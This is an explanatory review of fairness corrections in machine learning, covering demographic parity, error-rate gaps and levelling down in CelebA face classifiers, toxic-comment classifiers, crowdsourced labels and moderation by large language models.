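Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, develop the point about error-rate gaps with a standard decomposition. Leaving out some weights, a model's expected error on a new case is

error = noise + bias + variance

Noise comes from identical inputs with different labels. Bias is the error that remains however the training sample turns out, for instance because the model is too simple. Variance is the error that comes from having learned from one particular sample. For simple models on tabular data, noise and bias dominate. Both show up in the training data, so a penalty calculated there can balance them between groups. A deep network trained to convergence has almost no bias, and the noise term is zero because each image has only one recorded label. What remains is

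gap in error ≈ | men's variance − women's variance |

and only images held out of training can reveal it.

Setting the noise to zero is partly a choice about how to categorize error. Annotators could easily disagree about who has narrow eyes or is chubby, and under this choice their disagreement on new images counts as variance, even though more training data would not remove the resulting error.

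Zietlow and colleagues studied only error-based criteria, which a perfect classifier satisfies, and say that their analysis doesn't cover demographic parity. In their main experiment, they trained ResNet50 networks (a common design for image recognition) on 13 CelebA labels, with gender as the protected attribute. They tested a penalty on the gap in true-positive rates between the two groups, Fair Mixup, which smooths predictions across blends of images from the two groups, and a method that uses an adversary. They also tried adding synthetic faces to the training set. Each method has its own uncorrected baseline, and the figures are averages over the labels.

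| Method | Accuracy, better group | Accuracy, worse group | Overall true-positive rate | True-positive gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 94.5% → 94.4% | 90.1% → 87.9% | 67.9% → 54.2% | 12.5 → 3.8 |
| Fair Mixup | 93.9% → 90.4% | 91.4% → 86.4% | 79.1% → 46.7% | 8.0 → 3.6 |
| Adversary | 93.7% → 93.2% | 89.5% → 88.1% | 64.5% → 50.2% | 15.2 → 18.9 |
| Synthetic faces | 94.5% → 94.6% | 90.1% → 90.4% | 67.9% → 66.1% | 12.5 → 15.1 |

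The penalty cut the true-positive gap by more than two-thirds, but only because the network missed more positives in both groups. The higher of the two true-positive rates fell from 73.9% to 56.1%, and the lower from 61.3% to 52.3%. Accuracy fell much less because most of the 13 labels are rare, so a network can miss many positives while still classifying nearly every face correctly.

Zietlow and colleagues summarise their results by saying that all groups lost performance and the best-performing ones lost more. The true-positive rates under the penalty fit that summary, but the worse group lost more accuracy than the better group under all three corrections. Under the penalty, the better group lost only 0.04 points of accuracy. Synthetic faces raised accuracy in both groups while the true-positive gap widened, so a paper that reported only the gap would have ranked the methods almost in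 reverse.

A network with a separate output for each gender raised the lower true-positive rate from 57.1% to 66.1% and narrowed the gap between the groups from 15.2 to 9.6 points. Accuracy still fell slightly in both groups.

### The levelling-down objection

Philosophers call it levelling down when a policy achieves equality by making the better-off worse off without helping anyone. Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell made this a general objection to fair machine learning in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023). Suppose a screening program finds 90% of the cancers in one group and 70% in another. Lowering the first rate to 70% would close the gap, but more people in the first group would have an undetected cancer and nobody in the second would be better off. The three researchers propose setting a minimum rate that the system must reach for every group, instead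 of penalising the difference between groups.

One can defend some levelling down by arguing that unequal treatment is itself a harm, for example because it stigmatises a group. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell reply to such defences that researchers rarely measure or report what they would need to justify the loss.

The objection applies less directly to demographic parity when the number of people selected is fixed. If an employer is filling 100 jobs, hiring fewer men means hiring more women, so some people gain. A face classifier has no fixed number of faces to label blond or smiling, so a correction can equalise the rates by adding mistakes in both groups.

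### How a parity penalty makes use of gender

The most accurate way to reach demographic parity is to use a different decision threshold for each group. A network given only photographs can imitate this by inferring each person's gender. *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2022) tested whether networks trained with a parity penalty do this.

The experiments used each of nine CelebA attributes as the label, with each of the others as the protected attribute, which gives 72 pairs. For every pair, ResNet50 networks were trained at twelve penalty strengths, starting from zero. Each network was then frozen, and a linear classifier, called a probe, was trained to predict the protected attribute from the network's last layer. If the penalty worked by removing information about the attribute, stronger penalties should have made the probe less accurate.

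In 71 of the 72 pairs, the probe tended to become more accurate as the penalty grew, and the trend was statistically significant in 62. With Attractive as the label, the probe's accuracy at predicting gender rose by more than eight percentage points, to 98%. With Smiling, the largest rise was about 18 points. In plots of the last layer for Smiling, men and women are mixed together in the ordinary network but form largely separate clusters in the penalised one.

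That shows only that information about gender is easy to read from the network. To find out whether it affects decisions, Lohaus and colleagues built a comparison network with two outputs (the "heads" of the title). One output, f, scores the label and the other, g, predicts gender, with values close to 0 or 1. They combined the two into a single score,

F = f + a × g + c

and predicted positive when F was above zero. If g is 1 for men and 0 for women, this is the same as lowering the men's threshold for f by a, with c shifting the threshold for everybody. The design openly treats men and women differently.

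For each penalised network, they chose a and c so that the combined score imitated the network's decisions. On the Attractive label, the combined score agreed with the penalised network about as often as a second penalised network trained from a different random start did. Conversely, subtracting a multiple of g from the penalised network's score approximately recovered the decisions of an ordinary network.

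Finally, they replaced each person's g with the typical value for the other gender and counted how many predictions changed. For the networks closest to parity on Attractive, predictions changed for up to 30% of people. Retraining from a new random start changes only about 7%, so chance can't explain most of this.

The evidence for Smiling is much weaker. The penalty reduced the parity gap only from about 15 points to 10, and swapping the inferred gender changed few predictions. Lohaus and colleagues say it is difficult in such cases to determine whether the network treats the groups differently.

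This matters in the United States, where the law distinguishes unequal outcomes from unequal treatment. A 1991 amendment to the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to use different cut-off scores for different races or sexes on employment tests, even as a remedy. Developers sometimes choose penalties over group-specific thresholds because a model trained with a penalty doesn't take the protected attribute as an input. Lohaus and colleagues argue that a court should look at how a system behaves, and that a network that infers gender and adjusts its threshold is also likely to break the law. They limit the claim to some methods on some datasets and call for a change in the law to allow such corrections.

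They did not test adversarial training. If it succeeds, a probe should predict gender from the last layer no better than chance, although earlier layers may still encode it.

### An adversary on eight labels

In *Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints*, Kamalaruban, Burrell and colleagues (2025) trained an adversary on eight CelebA labels. They started from a vision transformer, an image network with 86 million weights already trained on other pictures. Low-rank adaptation keeps those weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter.

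In the study's scenario, a developer has the labels and a compliance officer has the gender data. They may exchange adapters but no data. The officer trains one adapter to make gender hard to predict, the developer trains another to predict the label, and they take turns. The developer's adapter has no penalty of its own, so it may bring back information about gender that the officer's adapter removed. This could be one reason the correction was weak.

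The table gives averages over three runs, ordered by the parity gap of the ordinary network. Gaps are in percentage points.

| Label | Parity gap | True-positive gap | False-positive gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wearing Hat | 6.6 → 6.6 | 2.8 → 1.3 | 0.9 → 1.2 | 98.5% → 97.2% |
| Bald | 8.6 → 12.8 | 43.3 → 2.5 | 3.8 → 8.3 | 98.3% → 95.0% |
| Eyeglasses | 10.6 → 11.0 | 0.5 → 1.1 | 0.7 → 1.5 | 99.5% → 98.8% |
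| Black Hair | 13.3 → 10.8 | 1.1 → 3.3 | 6.7 → 6.0 | 89.0% → 85.8% |
| Smiling | 14.6 → 11.6 | 4.2 → 3.2 | 0.6 → 2.3 | 93.0% → 90.1% |
| Blond Hair | 27.4 → 22.4 | 16.7 → 15.7 | 8.2 → 4.5 | 93.7% → 91.4% |
| Young | 30.3 → 36.1 | 14.5 → 26.9 | 11.5 → 23.9 | 86.6% → 73.5% |
| Attractive | 46.9 → 40.2 | 26.4 → 26.5 | 22.8 → 24.0 | 82.9% → 74.0% |

The parity gap fell for four of the eight labels, though for Attractive the results varied so much between runs that the fall may be due to chance. Accuracy fell for all eight. For Black Hair, the true-positive gap tripled but remained small as the parity gap narrowed. For Young, the adversary made every measure worse.

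The large change in the true-positive gap for Bald means very little. A random sample the size of the test set, 15% of CelebA, should contain only two or three bald women, so correctly classifying one more of them raises the women's true-positive rate by 50 or 33 percentage points.

#### How the parity gap narrowed

Kamalaruban and colleagues also report the ratio of the two genders' rates. The difference and the ratio together determine both rates, at least approximately, so readers can work out how each gender's rate changed.

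On Blond Hair, the share of men classified as blond rose from about 4% to 8%, although only about 2% of the men are blond. The share of women classified as blond fell by about one point. Most of the narrowing of the gap therefore came from false positives among men, whose false-positive rate rose from about 2% to 6%. The true-positive rate fell from 97% to 93% for women and from 80% to 77% for men. Accuracy fell by about one point for women and four for men, which is levelling down in the strict sense. On Black Hair, the false-positive rate rose from about 16% to 19% for one group and from about 9% to 13% for the other.

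On Attractive, the parity gap fell by 6.7 points while both error-rate gaps stayed about the same. By the three-term formula, the whole fall must have come from the base-rate term, which shrinks when a classifier gets worse at telling positives from negatives. Accuracy also fell by nearly nine points, which fits this explanation.

Kamalaruban and colleagues prefer another method, which penalises overlap between the label adapter's weights and those of an adapter trained to predict gender. It maintained or slightly raised accuracy on all eight labels, but it changed the parity gap by at most half a point, so it hardly works as a demographic-parity correction.

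### Does the strength of the link predict the outcome?

If dependence between gender and the label determined what a correction does, labels with a stronger link should show larger changes in the true-positive gap. Kamalaruban and colleagues don't report base rates by gender, but the ordinary network's parity gap is a usable substitute. It puts Bald, Blond Hair and Attractive in the same order as their base-rate gaps of 5, 22 and 40 points. (The parity gaps are larger, partly because the training oversampled the rarer class.)

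In this experiment, this measure of a label's link to gender did not reliably predict how the true-positive gap changed. The rank correlation between the two is 0.54 across the eight labels, which is not statistically significant; with so few labels, it would have to reach about 0.74. It falls to 0.35 without the unreliable figure for Bald. Young and Attractive have two of the strongest links to gender, yet the true-positive gap nearly doubled for one and did not change for the other.

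Lohaus and colleagues report the accuracy of their two-output network when it had to remove 50% of the original parity gap and when it had to remove 80%. The difference between the two figures is the accuracy lost by removing a further 30% of the original gap.

| Label | Ordinary parity gap, from Kamalaruban and colleagues (points) | Accuracy lost between 50% and 80% reduction (points) |
|---|---|---|
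| Eyeglasses | 10.6 | 1.3 |
| Black Hair | 13.3 | 0.2 |
| Smiling | 14.6 | 1.1 |
| Young | 30.3 | 1.6 |
| Attractive | 46.9 | 3.2 |

The accuracy loss rises with the gap for every attribute except Eyeglasses. This is probably because Eyeglasses resembles the earlier clear-cut dataset, where every change made for parity adds an error. Closing 30% of its 10.6-point gap by changing predictions only for men, who are about 42% of the people in CelebA, should lower accuracy by about 3.2 × 0.42, or 1.3 points, which matches the observed loss. Black Hair is closer to the uncertain dataset, since many people have hair that could be labeled either black or brown.

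The comparison is only rough because it combines gaps and losses from different networks. *FAIRSPLIT* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test by varying only the base-rate gap. As the gap grew from 5 to 45 points, the correction's reduction in average precision, a measure of how well the scores rank positives above negatives, rose from 0.9 to 6.7 points.

### Results from 2026

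Some recent studies report demographic parity on CelebA but not the gaps in error rates between groups. One is *MIFair* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026), which penalised the mutual information between the prediction and membership of four groups, formed by combining gender with the label Chubby. On the task of classifying hair as blond, brown or black, the strongest penalty reduced mutual information by 96% and accuracy by 9.1%.

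Shkabrii and colleagues report both kinds of gap for eight corrections, with Attractive as the label. Their method divides a network's internal representation into two parts. The classifier uses only the first, which training penalises for depending on gender, while the second collects the information about gender. For every method, they chose the setting with the smallest parity gap among those that kept at least 95% of the ordinary network's average precision. The table shows the ordinary network and five of the corrections, averaged over five runs.

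| Method | Parity gap (points) | True-positive gap (points) | True-positive gap + false-positive gap (points) | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.8 | 36.8 | 75.0 | 84.5% |
| Adversary | 45.9 | 26.0 | 57.1 | 84.9% |
| Mutual-information penalty | 25.1 | 3.1 | 13.5 | 80.6% |
| Kernel-based dependence penalty | 23.9 | 3.3 | 11.6 | 81.3% |
| Penalty on the largest gap at any cut-off | 20.4 | 3.2 | 9.8 | 80.6% |
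| Divided representation | 18.3 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 80.4% |

Here the parity gap and the error-rate gaps shrank together, and the three-term formula shows why. The ordinary network's parity gap was 52.8 points, larger than the base-rate gap of 40. About 37 points of the parity gap came from unequal error rates and only about 15 from base rates. A correction can remove the 37 points by treating men and women with the same label more alike, and the best methods removed roughly that much.

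None of the methods came close to demographic parity. If the divided-representation network reduced its parity gap to zero and still told positives from negatives as well as before within each gender, its error-rate gaps would have to reopen in men's favour, by at least 15 points on average. Shkabrii and colleagues ran the same methods on the Adult dataset, where most methods reduced the parity gap to less than four points. The true-positive gap then grew from 9.3 points to between 22 and 34 for every method except their own.

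The image networks were small and trained for only 150 steps, in batches of 128 images. They saw about 19,000 images, roughly an eighth of the training set, so they can't have memorised the labels, and the argument about vanishing training errors doesn't apply to them. Longer training might give different results.

Shkabrii and colleagues also tried their method on three large pretrained image networks without changing the networks. They used the label High Cheekbones to learn how to divide the representation, then trained a new classifier for Young on the part meant to be free of gender, this time without any gender data. The parity gaps fell from 21–24 points to 9–12, and the true-positive gaps fell from 5–7 points to less than one. The protection carried over to the second label, though they chose one related to the first. It also depends on the kind of classifier. A linear classifier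 like theirs finds little gender information in that part of the representation, but they report that a non-linear probe can still recover it.

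## What happens in toxic-comment classifiers?

A comment classifier can use identity words in the text, whereas a face classifier has to infer gender from an image. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) reports that early classifiers gave the sentence "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. They were trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which raters had labeled as toxic or not. The researchers worked at Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, a service that scores comments for websites.

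### How an identity word comes to signal toxicity

The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test set, then

P(toxic | contains "gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 58%

The same calculation gives about 38% for "homosexual", 19% for "muslim" and 11% for "black". These figures are rough because the published frequencies are rounded.

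Suppose a simple classifier treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. "Gay" is about 13 times as common in toxic comments as in other comments, so the classifier multiplies the odds of toxicity by 13 when the word appears. This raises the estimated chance that a comment is toxic from 9.6% to 58%. The other words in "I am a gay man" are too common to change the estimate much, so the classifier flags the sentence. A longer comment has more words that can outweigh "gay".

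The neural network Dixon and colleagues used can take context into account, but it learns to do so only if ignoring context causes enough errors in training. By the calculation above, only about 270 of the 127,820 comments were harmless and contained "gay".

For each over-represented word, they added harmless passages from Wikipedia articles until the share of examples containing the word that were toxic matched the share in the whole dataset. They did this separately for comments of different lengths, since toxic comments tend to be short. They added 4,620 passages in total, and roughly 3,200 would have been needed for "gay" alone. Like reweighting Adult until income and sex are independent, this removes the dependence between attribute and label from the training data.

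They tested the result on 77,000 artificial sentences, made by inserting identity words into templates such as "I hate all …" and "… people are just like everyone else". The table gives the AUC, the chance that a toxic text scores higher than a harmless one, averaged over ten training runs. The last two columns add up how far each identity word's error rate is from the overall rate.

| Training data | AUC, Wikipedia comments | AUC, templates | False-positive differences | False-negative differences |
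|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.960 | 0.952 | 74.1 | 36.7 |
| With random Wikipedia passages | 0.957 | 0.946 | 77.7 | 36.9 |
| With passages containing identity words | 0.959 | 0.960 | 52.9 | 30.7 |

A sum of 74 isn't possible for about fifty words in a single model, so the sums probably cover all ten runs. If so, a word's false-positive rate differed from the overall rate by about 15 points on average before the remedy and by 10 to 11 points after it. Random passages didn't help, so the gain came from the identity words, not the extra data.

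For each identity, half of the template sentences that mention it are toxic, so the base-rate gap between identities is zero, unlike in real comments.

Dixon and colleagues also point out that who is harmed depends on how a site uses the scores. If the site deletes every comment that scores above a cut-off, people who write about being gay lose their comments. If moderators read the highest-scoring comments first and publish the acceptable ones, the same people may see their comments appear sooner than other people's.

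### Five measures for Civil Comments

Two years later, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues released the Civil Comments labels and five measures of bias in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019). None of the measures requires a cut-off, because different websites choose different ones. Three are AUCs that compare comments mentioning an identity with all other comments (the "background").

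- Subgroup AUC uses only comments that mention the identity. It is low if the model can't tell toxic from harmless among them.
- Background-positive, subgroup-negative AUC compares harmless comments that mention the identity with toxic comments from the background. It is low if the harmless ones score too high, which leads to false positives.
- Background-negative, subgroup-positive AUC compares toxic comments that mention the identity with harmless ones from the background. A low value warns of missed toxicity.

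The other two measures, the average equality gaps, compare comments with the same label. The negative average equality gap is the chance that a random harmless comment mentioning the identity scores higher than a random harmless comment from the background, minus one half. The positive gap is the same quantity for toxic comments. Each gap is zero if neither group tends to score higher among comments with that label, so these measures follow the logic of equalised odds, not demographic parity.

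Borkan and colleagues used these measures to compare the first version of Perspective's toxicity model with the sixth, which Jigsaw had trained with the added harmless text. On the template sentences, the first version separated toxic from harmless sentences containing "homosexual" almost perfectly (subgroup AUC 0.98). But a harmless sentence with that word scored lower than a toxic background sentence only 43% of the time, which is worse than chance. The sixth version raised this figure to 91%, and raised the figure for "gay" from 57% to 84%.

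The negative equality gap for "homosexual" fell only from 0.50 to 0.45. So in the sixth version, a harmless sentence with the word still scored higher than a harmless background sentence about 95% of the time. The difference in scores had become small enough that a single cut-off could usually separate harmless sentences with the word from toxic ones, but a site with a low cut-off would still remove too many of the harmless ones.

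Both models did worse on real comments than on templates. They tended to score harmless comments about identities too high, especially those about Black, gay and Jewish people. The sixth version improved on comments under 100 characters, where the added text was concentrated, but its performance across all lengths changed little. It did not improve for identities such as Black and Asian, for which Jigsaw had added no text.

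### What equal flagging would require

For a comment classifier, demographic parity means flagging the same share of comments whatever identity they mention. At the toxicity rates from *WILDS*, 1,000 comments that mention Black people would include 315 toxic ones, and 1,000 that mention Christians would include 94. Even a classifier that ranked every toxic comment above every harmless one would have to make at least 221 errors to flag both sets equally often.

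| Share flagged in both sets | Toxic comments missed, mentioning Black people | Harmless comments flagged, mentioning Christians |
|---|---|---|
| 9.4% | 221 of 315 (70%) | none |
| 20% | 115 of 315 (37%) | 106 of 906 (12%) |
| 31.5% | none | 221 of 906 (24%) |

At the lowest flagging rate, most of the abuse in comments about Black people stays online, while at the highest, a quarter of the harmless comments about Christians are removed. Someone wrongly selected for a job or loan at least receives it, but wrongly flagging a comment benefits nobody, and abuse that stays online can hurt the people it mentions.

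Equal flagging would make more sense if the recorded toxicity rates differed only because raters judged some identities more harshly.

### Ordinary and group-aware training

*WILDS* pairs each of eight identities with each of two labels, toxic and harmless, and scores a model by its accuracy in the worst of the sixteen resulting cells. Accuracy is the true-positive rate in a toxic cell and the true-negative rate in a harmless one. The baseline model is DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, and the figures are averages over five runs.

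| Training | Average accuracy | Accuracy in the worst cell |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Equal weight for toxic and harmless comments | 89.8% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO on toxic and harmless comments | 90.2% | 69.1% |
| Equal weight for four cells | 89.2% | 66.2% |
| Four cells, with a penalty on differences in representation | 88.7% | 65.6% |
| Four cells, with invariant risk minimisation | 88.8% | 66.3% |
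| Group DRO on four cells | 89.9% | 70.0% |

Each of the four cells combines a label with whether the comment mentions Black people. During training, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) gives more weight to whichever group currently has the highest loss.

Average accuracy can conceal poor detection of toxic comments because they are rare. About 11% of the comments with identity annotations are toxic, so a model that never flagged anything would have an average accuracy of about 89% and a worst-cell accuracy of zero. The ordinary model did worst on toxic comments that mention religions other than Christianity and Islam. It missed about 43% of them, a higher error rate than it had for any group of harmless comments.

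Giving toxic and harmless comments equal weight, with no information about identities, achieved most of the gain that *WILDS* attributes to group DRO's extra weight on a minority. It raised worst-cell accuracy from 56.0% to 69.2%, and the further increase to 70.0% with group DRO is smaller than the variation between runs. Adding cells for Black people slightly improved results for comments about them but worsened results for some others, such as harmless comments that mention LGBTQ people. A version with 512 groups, one for every combination of label and identities, did about as well as the other group DRO models.

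*WILDS* also lists accuracy by identity for the model trained with group DRO on the label alone. Combining these accuracies with the numbers of test comments gives the share of all comments that the model flagged.

| Identity mentioned | Base rate of toxicity | Toxic comments flagged | Harmless comments flagged | All comments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian | 9.4% | 69.2% | 7.4% | 13.2% |
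| Female | 13.8% | 73.7% | 10.0% | 18.8% |
| Other religions | 14.9% | 72.0% | 12.6% | 21.4% |
| Male | 15.4% | 75.1% | 11.6% | 21.4% |
| Muslim | 23.3% | 72.1% | 19.3% | 31.6% |
| LGBTQ | 27.5% | 73.7% | 24.0% | 37.7% |
| White | 28.2% | 78.8% | 26.6% | 41.3% |
| Black | 31.5% | 79.6% | 27.8% | 44.1% |

The false-positive rate almost always rises with the base rate. A harmless comment that mentions Black people is nearly four times as likely to be flagged as one that mentions Christians, and harmless comments about white people are flagged almost as often as those about Black people. We would expect this pattern if the model had learned to associate certain identities with toxicity, but the pattern doesn't prove that it did. Harmless comments about race may more often discuss racism or quote insults, which would make them harder to distinguish from abuse even if the model ignored identity.

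The parity gap between comments about Black people and comments about Christians is 30.9 points, compared with a base-rate gap of 22.1. By the three-term formula, 14.0 points come from the difference in false-positive rates, 3.3 from the difference in true-positive rates and 13.7 from the difference in base rates. A correction could therefore remove more than half of the parity gap by flagging comments with the same label, toxic or non-toxic, at the same rate in both groups. To remove the rest, it would have to flag comments about Black people less often than comments about Christians with the same label.

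### Reversing the link between identity and toxicity

A word that signals toxicity on one website may not do so on another. In *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, Adragna, Madras and colleagues (2020) tested an extreme version of this problem. They selected comments from Civil Comments to make two training sets and a test set of equal size. In each set, half of the comments were toxic and half mentioned a chosen identity, but the link between toxicity and mentions of that identity varied across the sets.

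| Set | Toxic, among comments that mention the identity | Toxic, among the others |
|---|---|---|
| First training set | 80% | 20% |
| Second training set | 90% | 10% |
| Test set | 10% | 90% |

A classifier that used only the identity would be right about 85% of the training comments and 10% of the test comments.

They compared ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features that predict the label in the same way in every training set. In its practical form, it minimises the sum, over the training sets, of

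error + λ × (slope)²

The slope measures how quickly the error in that set changes when all the model's scores are multiplied by a number slightly different from one. If the slope is zero in every set, making the scores slightly stronger or weaker would not reduce the error in any of them. A model that relies on identity can't have a zero slope in every set, because the best weight for identity is larger in the 90% set than in the 80% set. The penalty therefore pushes the model towards other features.

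Both models were logistic regressions that took as input a list of numbers produced from each comment by a pretrained language model. The table shows averages over ten runs, with ordinary training before the arrow and invariant learning after it. The last identity covers mental illness and intellectual or learning disabilities. The equalised-odds gap is the average of the gaps in false-positive and false-negative rates.

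| Identity | Accuracy, training conditions | Accuracy, link reversed | Equalised-odds gap, link reversed (points) | Parity gap, link reversed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 85.3% → 80.6% | 48.2% → 58.1% | 49.6 → 29.8 | 10.3 → 2.4 |
| Muslim | 84.7% → 81.1% | 48.6% → 57.0% | 48.8 → 32.5 | 9.8 → 2.0 |
| LGBTQ | 84.4% → 78.7% | 55.7% → 60.5% | 38.2 → 23.6 | 2.3 → 4.3 |
| Neurodiverse | 83.0% → 80.3% | 63.0% → 62.5% | 26.9 → 25.0 | 5.5 → 5.4 |

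Invariant learning was 5 to 10 points more accurate on the reversed data for three of the four identities, but 4 to 6 points less accurate under training conditions. Its accuracy was still far below the 80.3% that Adragna and colleagues reached with comments that mention no identity, which they use as a rough upper limit.

For LGBTQ comments, the ordinary model had a parity gap of only 2.3 points, although it misclassified about 44% of the test comments and had an equalised-odds gap of 38 points. A perfect classifier would have had a parity gap of 80 points, because 10% of the comments about LGBTQ people were toxic, compared with 90% of the others. The ordinary model's gap was small because it flagged too many harmless comments about LGBTQ people and missed too many toxic ones about other subjects, which nearly cancelled the difference in base rates. When invariant learning reduced these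 errors, the parity gap grew.

The ordinary model's accuracies and equalised-odds gaps imply parity gaps twice as large as those in the table. For comments about Black people, for example, the gap would be about 21 points instead of 10. The published parity figures may have been halved by mistake. Even doubled, they are much smaller than the gaps in error rates.

To check that the gain came from relying less on identity, Adragna and colleagues gave both models an extra input indicating whether a comment mentioned the identity. On the reversed data, the ordinary model lost 8 to 16 points of accuracy, while the invariant model lost 2 to 6.

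They also tested what the invariant model used instead. They represented each comment by either the sum or the average of numerical vectors for its words. The average carries much the same information about meaning but not about length. With the sum, invariant learning classified about 62% of the reversed comments correctly. With the average, it classified about 50% correctly in both training and test conditions, the same as guessing. The invariant feature was therefore probably the comment's length. Flagging comments by length is fairer than flagging them by identity, but length isn't what makes a comment toxic, and it would be of little use on a site that limits the length of posts.

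The gain may also be somewhat overstated, since they used results from the reversed data to choose each model's settings. In *WILDS*, where the link keeps its natural direction and strength, invariant risk minimisation did no better than the reweighting the researchers had built it on. They also ended up choosing the weakest penalty they tried.

### Parity in the labels

One can apply demographic parity when combining the raters' judgements into a label, instead of changing the classifier. In *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026) prove that with enough competent raters, the parity gap in majority-vote labels approaches the gap in the true labels exponentially fast as more people rate each item.

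If the competent raters are each right at least 75% of the time and the others may be wrong every time, the guarantee requires more than two-thirds of the crowd to be competent.

With few raters, a majority vote can enlarge a shared bias. If each of five raters independently calls 60% of the comments about one group toxic and 50% of the comments about another, the majority vote labels 68% and 50% toxic, so the gap grows from 10 points to 18. In Singer and colleagues' simulations where most raters were competent, majority voting amplified bias when there were fewer than 15 raters.

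The effect depends on how common the label is. If the same five raters called 20% and 10% of the comments toxic, the majority would do so for only 5.8% and 0.9%, and the gap would shrink to about 5 points. Toxicity is rare in Civil Comments, so majority voting may well reduce the gap there. (Real raters also agree more than these examples assume, because they are reading the same comment.)

Singer and colleagues then propose an algorithm, FairCrowd, that keeps the parity gap of the combined labels below a chosen limit. It starts with an estimate of the probability that each comment is toxic, such as the share of raters who said so, and applies a different cut-off to each group. The cut-offs follow the formula that Zeng and colleagues derived for classifiers. Because many comments have the same share of votes, the algorithm randomly labels some of those that fall exactly at the cut-off.

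One test compared FairCrowd with an older method that flips labels until the parity gap closes. It used 5,000 comments from Civil Comments, with a median of four ratings each. The protected attribute was whether a comment mentioned a group that faces discrimination, and the permitted gap ranged from 1 to 8 points. FairCrowd's labels matched the reference labels better, especially under strict limits. FairCrowd changes the closest decisions first, while the older method discards information about how divided the raters were. Stricter limits generally made the labels less accurate.

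If comments about some groups really are toxic more often, forcing parity on the labels must make some of them wrong, just as forcing parity on a classifier must make some of its predictions wrong. A later model trained and tested on those labels could reach parity with no measured loss of accuracy, because its accuracy would be measured against the wrong labels.

### Moderation by large language models

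Many websites now judge comments by giving a general-purpose language model written instructions instead of training a classifier on labeled comments. These models still flag a lot of harmless text, but there is less evidence that they do so more often for some identities than for others.

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) gave thirteen models the same 1,400 or so items, half of them harmful. The share of harmless items flagged ranged from 6% for GPT-4.1 mini to 85% for Llama-3.1-8B. One harmless item was a person's remark that coming out to their parents had been hard but freeing. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B flagged it, while Gemma-2-9B did not.

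The case closely resembles "I am a gay man", but on its own it is weak evidence about identity, because Llama flagged most harmless items on any subject and Mistral flagged 40% of them. Hu does not break down the errors by group. Models built for moderation raised fewer false alarms on average, but some missed much of the harmful text. ShieldGemma missed half of it, partly because its policy covers only four kinds of harm.

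Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, looked for patterns in the false positives on Civil Comments. They took short, harmless comments that a model had flagged even though they contained no offensive words, and asked the same model to imagine who had written each one and in what situation. They then measured whether the imagined scene was closer to a given topic than the comment was, and did the same for harmless comments the model had not flagged, as a comparison. False positives were strongly associated with politics in all three models tested. The association with race was weak, and close to zero for Black people.

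An imagined scene may not reflect how a model reached its decision, so they also tested the effect of context directly by adding a short introduction to each of 5,000 harmless comments. The introduction presented the comment as part of a discussion about some topic. Compared with a neutral introduction, one about Republicans raised the false-positive rate by 0.2 points for GPT-4 Turbo, 1.2 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1.1 for Llama-3.1 8B. One about Democrats raised it by at most 0.4 points. These effects are small, and the test did not include race, religion, gender or sexual orientation.

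In a more relevant audit of commercial moderation services, also from 2025, David Hartmann and colleagues concluded that the services moderate speech about particular groups too much in some cases and too little in others. The models tested by Hu and by Wang and colleagues are older or smaller than the best ones of late 2026, and neither of those two studies compares false-positive rates across protected groups.

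## Do corrections that condition on the label work better?

Demographic-parity corrections compare all men with all women. Corrections that condition on the label compare only people with the same label, such as high-earning men with high-earning women, and usually aim at equalised odds. They are better at closing error-rate gaps, but they leave part of the parity gap in place.

They also avoid the direct conflict with base rates. Under equalised odds, with a true-positive rate of t and a false-positive rate of f, the parity gap is the base-rate gap times (t − f), so Zhao and Gordon's limit becomes

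(men's error rate) + (women's error rate) ≥ base-rate gap × (1 − t + f)

On Adult, a classifier with a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups has a limit of 7.9%, compared with 19.7% under demographic parity. Zhao and colleagues write that the limit vanishes, which is strictly true only for a perfect classifier. But the limit shrinks as predictions improve, so base rates alone never force a classifier to make mistakes.

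### One adversary for each label

An adversary that receives everyone's representation can use any information about income to predict sex, because the two are correlated. The encoder then has to remove some information about income to hide sex. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by replacing the single adversary in Edwards and Storkey's design with two, one that predicts sex among people with high incomes and one that predicts it among people with low incomes. Everyone within each group has the same label, so information about the label doesn't help either adversary predict sex.

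If men and women with the same label end up with the same distribution of representations, every classifier built on them satisfies equalised odds.

The method also replaces average error with balanced error, the false-negative rate plus the false-positive rate. It does this by weighting each example by the inverse of its label's frequency. Only 24.6% of the people in Adult have high incomes, so missing a high earner counts about three times as much as wrongly selecting a low earner. The adversaries' errors are balanced too. About 85% of Adult's high earners are men, so without balancing, an adversary could guess "man" for every high earner and be right about 85% of the time.

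Zhao and colleagues use the balanced error because equalised odds doesn't equalise overall error rates. Under equalised odds,

gap in overall error = base-rate gap × |false-negative rate − false-positive rate|

Suppose a classifier misses 40% of Adult's high earners and wrongly selects 7% of its low earners, whatever their sex. It misclassifies 17.2% of the men and 10.7% of the women. A classifier that missed 18% of high earners and wrongly selected 18% of low earners would misclassify 18% of each sex. The second classifier closes the gap in overall error and misses far fewer high earners, but its error rate is higher for both sexes.

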